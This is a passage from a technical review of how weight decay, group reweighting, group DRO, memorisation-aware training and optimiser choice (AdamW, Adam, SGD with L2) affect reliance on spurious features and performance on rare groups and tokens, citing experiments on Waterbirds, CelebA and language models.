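| Bird, unclear birds memorised | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With λ = 0.0001, using the background and memorising the minority examples gives the lowest total of loss and weight penalty under both weightings. The loss is zero in every group, so giving a group more weight doesn't change the total. The memorised details don't help on new images, so the network relies on the background there.

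With λ = 0.1, memorising increases the weight penalty by more than it reduces the loss. Ordinary training now favours using the background, despite the high loss on the minority, because that loss gets only 5% of the weight. Balanced training gives the minority's loss more weight, so it favours using the bird. Group DRO does too, because it minimises the worst group's loss. This matches the Waterbirds results, where strong decay cut worst-group training accuracy to 35.7% in ordinary training but left it at 97.5% with group DRO.

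With ordinary training, the network also relies on the bird for some values of λ, but only from about 0.033 to 0.05. When the groups are weighted equally, this range extends to about 0.43. Above that, a network whose weights are all zero, with a loss of 0.69, has a lower total of loss and penalty. Increasing the decay in ordinary training can therefore help the minority at first and then hurt it, while balancing the groups allows much stronger decay before the network stops relying on the bird.

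Once the losses are no longer zero, training can also account for small groups generalising worse. In the Waterbirds network with strong decay and group DRO, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and one point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

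### Group weights fade as training continues

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that reweighting loses its effect in long training runs. They trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how often a network classified images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights gave the same prediction on 82% of test images, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

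An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored some of the effect of weighting examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, although practitioners often use it for the same purpose. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the size of the network's parameters, which an L2 penalty limits and dropout does not. Without a penalty, the parameters keep growing, and the few examples closest to the decision boundary eventually dominate the loss, however the researcher has weighted them.

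They saw this as a drawback, because the effect of the class weights then depends on λ, which has no obvious connection with how much each class should count. Their experiments contained no spurious feature, so the results support the explanation of why the effect of the weights fades, but not the claim that restoring it makes a network use the invariant feature.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explained this fading. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

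The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes those multiples, but the parameters still equal their starting values plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such set of parameters fits every example. Training that reaches zero loss therefore ends at the same parameters with or without reweighting.

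With a penalty, the weights matter again. Let X hold the training inputs as columns, let Q be a diagonal matrix of the example weights qᵢ, and let w₀ be the starting point. Zhai and colleagues penalise the distance from w₀, and their solution can be rearranged as

w = w₀ + X(XᵀX + λQ⁻¹)⁻¹(y − Xᵀw₀)

The example weights qᵢ appear only in the ratio λ/qᵢ, so each example effectively has its own penalty, which shrinks as its weight grows. On Waterbirds, balancing the groups raises the weight of a waterbird on land from 1/4,795 to 1/224, which makes its effective penalty about 21 times smaller. When λ is zero, the ratio is zero for every example, so the weights have no effect.

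Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Without a penalty, ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights. They still did so with a penalty of λ = 0.1, where the training loss stayed close to zero. At λ = 10, they reached different solutions, and none fitted the data perfectly.

For very wide networks trained with squared error, they prove that if a penalised, reweighted network has a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary unpenalised training by at most a constant times √ε. This limit grows only tenfold when ε grows a hundredfold. A penalty that barely raises the training loss therefore can't make reweighting useful. The theorem allows a stronger penalty to produce a different result from ordinary training, but it doesn't show that the result will be better for the minority.

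One of Sagawa and colleagues' results doesn't fit this account neatly. On Waterbirds with the standard penalty, both methods classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO was 16.9 points better on the worst group. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. For classification, Zhai and colleagues guarantee the same prediction only on inputs far enough from the decision boundary, and the required distance shrinks very slowly as the training loss falls. The theory also assumes very wide networks and very long training.

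Another possible reason is batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses to rescale the values inside the network. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights still affected a small residual network after 1,000 passes, but not when they removed batch normalisation. Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO gained nothing on CelebA with the same kind of network and the standard penalty.

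### Early stopping and smaller training sets

If strong decay helps by preventing memorisation, other ways of preventing it should work too. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several. Its reweighting method draws examples so that every group appears equally often in training. Its subsampling method discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

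They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with λ between 0.0001 and 1, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The table's last column shows how much the four-dataset average fell when they allowed only λ = 0.0001 and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Change with weak decay and no early stopping |
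|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | −9.4 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | −12.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | −10.3 |

The memorisation account explains why subsampling hardly needs weight decay or early stopping. In a balanced set, the background suggests the wrong label for half the images, so a network that relied on it would have to memorise that half. Using the bird is then an easier way to fit all the images. Reweighting makes the groups count equally but doesn't change the number of minority images, so a network can still memorise them easily.

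A short reweighted run has some of the same effect as subsampling. The best reweighted Waterbirds run stopped after three passes through the training data. By then, equal sampling would have drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times on average and missed about a third of the landbirds on land. The best group DRO run on CelebA stopped after about 15 passes and did not need strong decay (λ = 0.0001).

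The result for ordinary training is harder to explain, because ordinary training gives minority groups no extra weight but still lost 9.4 points with weak decay and no early stopping, nearly as much as group DRO. On CelebA, its five best combinations all used λ = 0.1, and the best reached 79.7% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8% from ordinary training at the same λ.

Idrissi and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher than Sagawa and colleagues did, so each step shrank the weights ten times as much. Under plain SGD, a weight that didn't affect the loss would have shrunk by about 40% over their best run and 6% over Sagawa and colleagues' run. Idrissi and colleagues chose the best of many runs by worst-group accuracy, while Sagawa and colleagues reported a fixed setting.

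So strong decay doesn't always hurt the minority in ordinary training. This is consistent with the numerical case, where ordinary training relies on the bird within a narrow range of λ. A search that scores each run on the worst group could find such a range. Ordinary training did 15.6 points worse across the four datasets when runs were chosen by average accuracy instead.

Subsampling normally requires group labels, but Fazla and Hashemi select a small training set without them. They first train a network to rely on the spurious feature, then train a second one to learn what the first misses. On Waterbirds, the two networks' losses over training indicate how hard each image's background and bird are to learn. Ordinary training on a tenth of the dataset, chosen using these losses, improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points.

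### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) give the most explicit version of the memorisation account in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They argue that a spurious correlation is especially harmful when the network can also memorise the exceptions to it. Their simulation has a small but reliable feature u, a feature s that is five times larger but agrees with the label on only 90% of training examples, and optional noise unique to each example.

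Without the noise, the model learned s first and got the minority wrong, but the remaining loss then made it shift to u, and it classified new minority examples correctly. With the noise, it used the noise to memorise the minority. Once the training loss reached zero, the loss no longer pushed the model to learn u, and it failed on new minority examples. They also prove a version of this for linear models whose L2 penalty goes to zero as the dataset grows. If the noise has enough dimensions and s is large enough, the model's predictions on new examples follow s alone.

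Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions on examples that a network has not seen:

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training data, in a way that encourages them to rely on spurious features.
2. Use each network to predict the labels of the half it didn't train on.
3. Convert these predictions into probabilities, based on how often each prediction goes with each true label.
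4. Train a new network, adding the logarithm of these probabilities to its scores before computing the loss.

Suppose the held-out probability of "landbird" is 0.9 for any bird on land. A landbird on land then starts with an advantage of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of the right answer. Its loss is already low, so learning the background reduces it little further. A waterbird on land starts with the same 2.2 in favour of the wrong answer, so its loss remains high until the network learns some other evidence that it is a waterbird.

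The table compares worst-group accuracy when all three methods use group labels to choose settings. Only group DRO also uses them in training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 73.8 | 74.0 |

MAT matched or slightly exceeded group DRO on all four datasets, and the largest λ in the search was 0.001, so strong decay is not necessary for high worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, average accuracy fell from 97.3% with ordinary training to 90.4% with MAT.

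Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much the network's confidence on each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image. After ordinary training, this dependence was greater for minority images than for majority ones, as expected if the network had memorised the minority images. Group DRO reduced the dependence somewhat. MAT reduced it further and made it similar across groups.

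They present MAT as less dependent on early stopping than reweighting, but this is doubtful. In their demonstration, shifting the scores changed the classifier that training eventually reached, but that shift grew with the model's weights, whereas MAT's shift has a fixed size. Zhai and colleagues point out that adding a fixed amount to the scores affects only the course of training, not the solution it approaches. All the MAT results above used early stopping, which may be essential to the method.

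Memorising isn't always harmful. In a regression example with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model could learn the true function and use faint example-specific features only to fit the leftover noise, with little effect on new data. When those features were ten times larger, the model relied on them instead of learning the whole function. Preventing memorisation should therefore help only when a model memorises examples in place of an invariant feature it could have learned.

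### Does decay protect the invariant feature?

In later work on model size, Sagawa and colleagues trained reweighted models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. Stronger regularisation improved worst-group accuracy in models large enough to fit all the training data, but reduced their average accuracy. It had little effect on either measure in smaller models. These results are evidence against the idea that strong decay helps by preserving invariant features directly, because it should then also help networks that are too small to memorise.

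On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of that group in testing. A network too small to memorise its training data thus gained some of the protection that strong weight decay gives a large one.

Weight decay therefore seems to help reweighting and group DRO mainly by preventing memorisation, while the group weights train the network to use the invariant feature. Group DRO leaves the representation almost unchanged and mostly improves the last layer, so there is little evidence that combining weight decay with group weights recovers features that ordinary training would have lost.

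## Does the effect depend on the optimiser and on how decay is applied?

The effect depends on both the optimiser and how decay is applied. In a controlled experiment with handwritten digits, AdamW did 30 points better than SGD with an L2 penalty on images where a shortcut pointed to the wrong label. When the same shortcut covered more of the inputs, AdamW did 23 points worse. The type of layer also matters. In layers followed by normalisation, which make up most of a ResNet, an L2 penalty mainly changes how far each training step moves the weights.

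### Coupled and decoupled decay in Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, m of the loss gradients g and v of their squares, and subtracts ηm/√v. The two forms of decay differ in where the penalty's gradient, λw, enters:

- **Coupled decay** adds λw to g before Adam updates m and v. The step is w ← w − ηm/√v.
- **Decoupled decay**, used in AdamW, computes m and v from g alone. The step is w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v.

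Coupled decay in Adam shrinks different weights by different fractions, because Adam divides the penalty term λw by √v. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ is 0.0001, but the gradients are typically about 0.1 for one weight and 0.001 for the other. Coupled decay shrinks the first weight by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, while decoupled decay shrinks both by 0.0001η. The division by √v changes only the path that training takes, because coupled Adam, like SGD with an L2 penalty, can settle only where g + λw = 0.

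Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, found that gradient strength relative to weight size varied about a hundredfold within a translation network. They also trained a network to play Atari games, including Breakout, where it scored 52 without decay, 48 with decoupled decay at λ = 0.0001 and 1 with coupled decay at the same λ. Coupled decay reached 89 at λ = 0.000001, so comparing the two forms at the same λ is not very informative. They concluded that decoupled decay is easier to tune but found no gain over well-tuned coupled decay.

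### A limit on each weight or on the total

In AdamW, if a weight's gradient stays constant, m/√v is +1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. The gradient term then moves the weight by η at each step, while decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|. The two cancel at |w| = 1/λ, so a constant gradient can't push the weight beyond that size.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, turned this into a theorem. If AdamW uses the full training set at every step and converges, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for the problem

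minimise L(w) subject to |wⱼ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight wⱼ

For a convex loss, that point is the true minimum within the limits. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the learning rate never rises but its sum over all steps is infinite, and that v is averaged over at least as long a window as m.

Each weight is limited separately, so the allowed region is a box. At the solution, the loss gradient is zero for any weight inside the box, as it would be without a penalty, and the limit affects only weights at the boundary. An L2 penalty, by contrast, acts on every weight. With a convex loss, it is equivalent to limiting the total norm, ‖w‖ ≤ R, for some R that depends on λ, so one weight can be large if the others are small.

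With routine decay, weights rarely come near the limit set by the box constraint. The common AdamW setting of λ = 0.01 puts that limit at 100, far larger than the weights in ordinary networks. Weights also need on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to approach the limit, or 100,000 steps at η = 0.001. The constraint is therefore more useful for predicting the effects of strong decay and long training than those of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

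### The same shortcut on 4 inputs or 196

Adam can reduce reliance on a shortcut even without decay. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer network trained to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with a small corner patch whose colour revealed the label. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, SGD scored 66.6% and Adam 86%. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They explain that gradient descent concentrates on the simplest feature, while Adam takes steps of similar size for every weight, which lets the network learn other features too.

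The optimiser also affected the representation. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining was 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues left the effect of weight decay open.

Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, studied that question with the same three digits. Each example consists of a 14 × 14 image and 196 extra numbers, which carry a shortcut whose sign agrees with the label on 95% of training examples. The shortcut occupies either 4 of the extra numbers, like a bright patch in the corner of a picture, or all 196, like a faint tint over the whole picture. Its total norm is 2.5 in both cases, so each number it uses has a magnitude of 1.25 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

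These versions differ only by a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles. With SGD and an L2 penalty, if the starting weights undergo the same change, so do all the gradients and penalty terms, and the network's outputs stay the same. With Adam, the outputs can change because it treats each coordinate separately.

The network has 64 hidden ReLU units and fixed output weights. Ortega trained it on 3,000 images at many decay strengths and compared the optimisers at the same training loss, 0.10. A model that used only the shortcut would reach a loss of about 0.20 at best. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when the shortcut was reversed, so that it always pointed to the wrong label, and when it was removed.

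| Training | Reversed, 4 inputs | Reversed, 196 inputs | Removed, 4 inputs | Removed, 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Adam, coupled decay | 46.4% | 50.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% | 98.3% | 94.3% |
| SGD, each weight limited | 76.4% | 20.8% | 98.0% | 93.6% |

Decay itself caused much of the accuracy loss on reversed images. With the shortcut on 4 inputs, AdamW's accuracy fell from 96.2% without decay to 75.0% at λ = 20. With the shortcut on 196 inputs, it fell from 95.7% to 31.9%. A stronger L2 penalty also made SGD rely more on the shortcut. As in the two-feature ridge example, the penalty moved weight to a shortcut that the model didn't need, since the digit alone determines the label. But λ = 20 is 2,000 times the common AdamW setting, so these results concern very strong decay.

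The networks had still learned the digits. Ortega fitted a new classifier to the hidden activations for images without the shortcut, and it identified the digit with 97.0–98.8% accuracy for every training method. The output weights were fixed, so decay must have changed the balance between features inside the hidden layer. On the image benchmarks, decay acted mainly through the last layer, but there too the invariant feature remained available and had too little influence.

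### Why the spread matters

Suppose that every weight must lie between −B and B, and that the shortcut is spread evenly over k inputs. Its direction is then a vector of length 1 with k entries of 1/√k. A hidden unit responds to it most strongly when all k weights equal B, which gives a response of

k × B × (1/√k) = B√k

If each weight is limited to B, the response is at most 2B for a feature with 4 inputs and 14B for one with 196. If the total norm is limited to R instead, the response is at most R in both cases. The features then also compete, because any weight on the shortcut leaves less norm for the digit. With the limit on each weight, a unit can raise all 196 shortcut weights to B without giving up any weight on the digit.

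To test whether the box alone can explain AdamW's results, Ortega trained plain SGD without decay and, after every step, cut back any weight that exceeded B (last row of the table). This closely reproduced AdamW's results. Limiting the total norm instead gave 47.1% in both versions, almost the same as the L2 penalty.

With the shortcut on 4 inputs, the average response to it reached 99% of the maximum that the box allows, so the box was limiting the shortcut. With the shortcut on 196 inputs, the response reached only 43% of its maximum, while 39% of the weights on the digit, the invariant feature, were within 10% of the box's limits. The box was then restricting the invariant feature and barely affecting the spurious one. AdamW follows this pattern less closely, since none of its shortcut weights came within 10% of 1/λ even in the 4-input version.

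Ortega also gives a linear example that can be solved exactly. The invariant feature covers four inputs and varies slightly in strength, and the shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of examples. In the table, w_u and w_s are the model's responses to the two features. The three limited models have the same squared error.

| Limit | w_u | w_s | Accuracy with shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.174 | 99.3% |
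| Total norm | 0.489 | 0.273 | 91.9% |
| Each weight, shortcut on 1 input | 0.501 | 0.251 | 94.3% |
| Each weight, shortcut on 4 inputs | 0.429 | 0.429 | 50.0% |

All three limits shrink w_u and raise w_s. In the last row, both features cover four inputs, so the box allows them the same maximum response, and the model reaches it for both. On reversed examples, the two responses cancel on average, and accuracy falls to chance.

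### Where the reversal stops

AdamW's advantage over SGD with an L2 penalty shrank steadily as the shortcut spread over more inputs, and became a disadvantage somewhere between 9 and 25. When Ortega instead spread the digit by applying random rotations to its pixels, and left the shortcut on 4 inputs, AdamW's lead grew from 30 to about 44 points. The relative spread of the two features therefore matters, and AdamW doesn't favour shortcuts as such.

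The reversal held up with new sets of digits, with trainable output weights, with different step sizes and with longer training. Ortega also measured worst-group accuracy on the new sets. AdamW was 35 to 36 points ahead with 4 inputs and 30 to 32 points behind with 196. Coupled Adam showed no clear reversal, although a modest one would have been hard to detect.

Other changes weakened or removed the effect. Doubling the shortcut's size eliminated AdamW's disadvantage in the 196-input version. When the shortcut agreed with the label on only 80% or 90% of training images, the gaps at the same training loss were at most 9 points, because a network must use the digit to reach a loss that low. At a higher loss, AdamW again did about 36 points worse with the spread-out shortcut. Rotating all the inputs together removed the difference between the two kinds of limit, but AdamW stayed 6 to 8 points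 ahead of SGD, and the box can't be the cause of that lead.

These results come from one small task in which the shortcut and the digit occupy separate inputs. In a photograph, the shortcut and the object overlap, and each layer of a deep network recombines its inputs, so the number of pixels a feature covers doesn't determine how many weights encode it in later layers. We therefore can't predict that AdamW will do worse on Waterbirds just from the fact that the background usually covers more pixels than the bird.

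### In normalised layers, decay sets the step size

Ortega's network has no normalisation layers, so shrinking its weights directly shrinks its outputs. A batch-normalised layer works differently. It takes the weighted sum w·x, subtracts the average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying w by a positive number α multiplies the sum, the average and the standard deviation by α, which leaves the output unchanged:

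L(αw) = L(w)

An L2 penalty on a normalised layer can't favour one mix of features over another. Weights of (0.1, 0) give the same output as (1, 0) at a hundredth of the penalty, so the model can reduce the penalty without spreading its weight over two features, which it needed to do in the ridge example. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that L2 has "no regularizing effect" when combined with normalisation and instead changes the learning rate.

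To see how, differentiate both sides of L(αw) = L(w), which gives

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α

Smaller weights therefore have larger gradients. Now write w = rd, where r is the norm of w and d is its direction, a vector of length 1. A gradient step becomes

rd − (η/r)∇L(d) = r(d − (η/r²)∇L(d))

Only d affects the output, and it moves as if the learning rate were η/r², where r = ‖w‖. This is the effective learning rate, and it quadruples if decay halves the norm.

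Without decay, the norm keeps growing. The loss does not change along w, so the gradient is at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras' theorem each step adds η²G²/r² to r², where G is the length of ∇L(d). Decay removes about 2ηλr² per step. The two balance when

r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

At that point each step has length ηG/r relative to a vector of length r, a ratio of

ηG/r² = √(2ηλ)

*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001 it is about 0.0045, so the direction turns by roughly a quarter of a degree per step. Raising λ a hundredfold makes the turn ten times larger. (van Laarhoven prints the balanced rate as √(η/λ), but the paper's own formulas for the norm and the effective learning rate give √(ηλ). Its experiments agree, since the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to λ.)

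Weight decay therefore cannot over-regularise a fully normalised layer in the ridge sense. It can still change which features the layer learns, but only through the size and noise of the layer's update steps. The final linear layer of a ResNet has no normalisation after it, so the ridge argument still applies there.

### Can a learning rate replace weight decay?

If decay works through the step size, other ways of producing the same steps should have the same effect. Van Laarhoven rescaled the weights of a small image network to a norm of 1 after every step, and the decay strength λ then made almost no difference to test error, except when λ was large. Bjorck and colleagues trained three image networks without decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled the weights to match the norms of networks trained with decay. The two sets of networks reached roughly the same test accuracy.

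D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, extended the argument to networks that are not strictly scale-invariant. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01 and initial learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. All three runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but the runs that started with larger learning rates had lower test error. The penalised loss alone therefore can't explain decay's effect on test accuracy.

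They also varied η and λ together on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest at about 0.005. They explain that decay stops the weights from growing without limit under cross-entropy, which keeps the loss above zero and SGD's steps noisy. They conjecture that this noise favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Test error rose when the product was too large, so over-regularisation can still occur, but this mechanism does not involve whether a feature is invariant.

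In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained with AdamW at λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, weight decay lowered the final training loss. Training without decay reproduced the whole loss curve when the learning rate copied the effective rate of the runs with decay. For AdamW that rate is η/‖w‖, because the size of Adam's steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. The match required full numerical precision, because the runs without decay became unstable in the usual reduced precision.

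D'Angelo and colleagues say in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they say it is seldom useful as one. The weaker claim is safer because, in Ortega's results, explicitly limiting the weights changes what a network relies on, at least without normalisation and under very strong decay. D'Angelo and colleagues measured only average performance, so their experiments don't show how the noisier steps affect minority groups.

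### Large learning rates and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested learning rates on data with shortcuts. In most of their experiments, they trained networks without weight decay, at a constant learning rate, until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

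Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST in which 2.5% of training images had a misleading colour, accuracy across learning rates ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for a ResNet-18, from 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet-50, and only from 72.7% to 76.1% for a simple fully connected network. On CelebA, using AdamW and a pretrained Swin Transformer, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.2%, which is still far below the nearly 90% that group DRO and last-layer retraining have reached.

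They also compared learning rates directly with L2 penalties. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each sweep. The last column combines a large learning rate with a range of penalties.

| Dataset | Learning rate varied | L2 varied | Large learning rate, L2 varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3–92.2% | 71.7–89.7% | 92.2–94.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3–47.5% | 24.2–47.1% | 46.9–48.3% |
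| Double MNIST | 88.1–96.4% | 86.8–97.1% | 96.7–97.8% |

MNIST-CIFAR joins a photograph to a digit that serves as the shortcut, and Double MNIST pairs a dim digit that determines the label with a brighter one that usually matches it. The best L2 penalty did about as well as the best learning rate on all three datasets. The ranges don't show which λ gave which result, but the lowest figures in the first two columns are so similar that they probably come from the weakest settings. If so, decay improved accuracy by 10 to 23 points, which is strong evidence that it doesn't generally suppress invariant features.

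A measure of how selectively hidden units respond to the true classes also peaked higher in the L2 sweeps than in the learning-rate sweeps. On Colored MNIST, its maximum was 0.87 with L2 and 0.64 with a large learning rate. The networks that reached these maxima may not be the most accurate ones.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large learning rates to the network's early mistakes. While the network still relies on the shortcut, a large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it misclassifies the minority with high confidence, and cross-entropy assigns a large loss to confident mistakes. For example, if there are two classes, the minority is 2.5% of the data, and every margin is 2 in size, positive for the majority and negative for the minority, then the minority contributes 30% of the total loss. If the margins are 6 in size, it contributes 98%. The effect is similar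 to giving the minority extra weight. In support of this, test accuracy rose with the minority's peak share of the loss during training.

This differs from Puli and colleagues' suggestion that large learning rates and strong decay help by keeping margins even. More even margins should bring the two groups' losses closer together, but on Double MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found that a high learning rate made the losses less even while still improving accuracy. The average majority loss was about 1% of the minority loss at a low learning rate and less than 0.001% at a high one.

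Under this explanation, weight decay could have opposing effects on the minority. It raises the effective learning rate in normalised layers, which should help the minority. But it also limits the scores in the final layer, which should make mistakes less confident and weaken the extra emphasis on the minority.

Experiments that vary λ at a fixed η therefore also change the effective learning rate of normalised layers. In the CelebA sweep by Izmailov and colleagues, the 39% shrinkage estimated for the strongest penalty would multiply a normalised layer's effective learning rate by up to 2.7. Some of the five-point improvement in worst-group accuracy may have come from those larger steps. Separating the effect of decay from that of step size would require a sweep that adjusts η to keep the effective learning rate constant as λ changes and measures worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer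 retraining.

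## Does weight decay harm rare classes and words when nothing is spurious?

Strong weight decay can harm rare classes and words even without spurious correlations, but tuned decay has usually raised accuracy on rare classes, though by less than on frequent ones. Because minority groups are small, rarity could explain some of the harm to them that might otherwise be attributed to spurious correlations. When strong decay lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in ordinary training, the small number of minority examples may have contributed, along with the misleading backgrounds.

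### The balance for a frequent and a rare feature

Suppose a feature equals 1 in a share p of the training examples and 0 in the rest, and the model should output 1 whenever the feature is present. With half the mean squared error and an L2 penalty, training minimises

(p/2)(1 − w)² + (λ/2)w²

Only the examples that contain the feature push its weight up, with an average strength of p(1 − w). Decay pulls the weight down by λw at every step, whether or not the feature appears. The two cancel at

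w = p/(p + λ)

| Share of examples with the feature | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.1% | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.01% | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

The minority score in the two-feature ridge example, 0.1/(0.1 + λ), has the same form, with twice the minority's share in place of p. So rarity caused part of the harm in that example, because few training examples distinguished u from s. A shortcut adds a score in favour of the wrong label. Without one, the rare feature's score approaches zero but never changes sign, although in a classifier with many classes, a frequent class can outscore a rare one well before the rare feature's score nears zero.

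The formula probably exaggerates the problem for deep networks. A rare class shares most of its hidden-layer weights with frequent classes, whose examples keep those weights from shrinking. Adam also narrows the gap between rare and frequent features. If a weight gets a gradient of size g on a share p of the steps, its average gradient is pg, but Adam divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, which is about g√p. The average update is then proportional to √p, so a thousandfold difference in frequency becomes about a 32-fold difference in update size. This holds only if the feature appears several times within the period over which Adam averages squared gradients.

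### Words that never appear in training

When p is zero, nothing opposes the decay. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and look up a list of weights, called an embedding, for each input token. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found 251 near-zero embeddings in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training data. All but one of the embeddings had a norm of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which matches what decay would produce over the whole training run with the model's learning rate and λ = 0.1.

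Every token that occurred in the sample had an embedding of ordinary size, between 0.11 and 0.60. But a token that appears once in the sample would appear about 14,000 times in the full 5.13 trillion tokens, so the comparison gives little evidence about tokens that the model saw only a few times.

Near-zero embeddings occurred in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables for input and output tokens, and in none of the 101 with a shared table. In a shared table, the loss also updates every token's embedding as a possible output, even if the token never occurs. Ordinary transformers mostly tolerate near-zero embeddings, but some newer architectures do not. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, tokens with these embeddings caused gradients so large that about 20% of steps lost their updates. Weight decay alone therefore harmed training on a less common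 language, with no shortcut involved.

### Rare words in the training loss

Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how weight decay affects tokens that are rare but present in the data in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*. They trained OpenELM models with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion, on two versions of the IMDB film review dataset, one with 25,000 reviews and one with 75,000. They used AdamW for 10,000 steps with weight decay λ between 0 and 2, and ran each setting with five random seeds.

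As λ increased, the loss rose substantially on tokens that occurred one to three times as the next token but hardly changed on those that occurred roughly 20,000 to 59,000 times. The table compares the ordinary average loss with a balanced average that counts every distinct token equally.

| λ | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss | Token-balanced training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
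| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the balanced loss by a factor of 2.5 but the average loss by only a third, so someone monitoring the average would see little of the effect on rare tokens. At λ = 0.1, a common setting for language models, both changes were small.

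These results come from the training text, so they don't establish that the models got worse at using rare words. No model can predict 98.8% of the tokens in unfamiliar reviews, so the networks must have memorised much of the data. Decay may only have made them less confident about memorised rare tokens, which might not matter on new text. Accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point, so the models still nearly always ranked the right token first.

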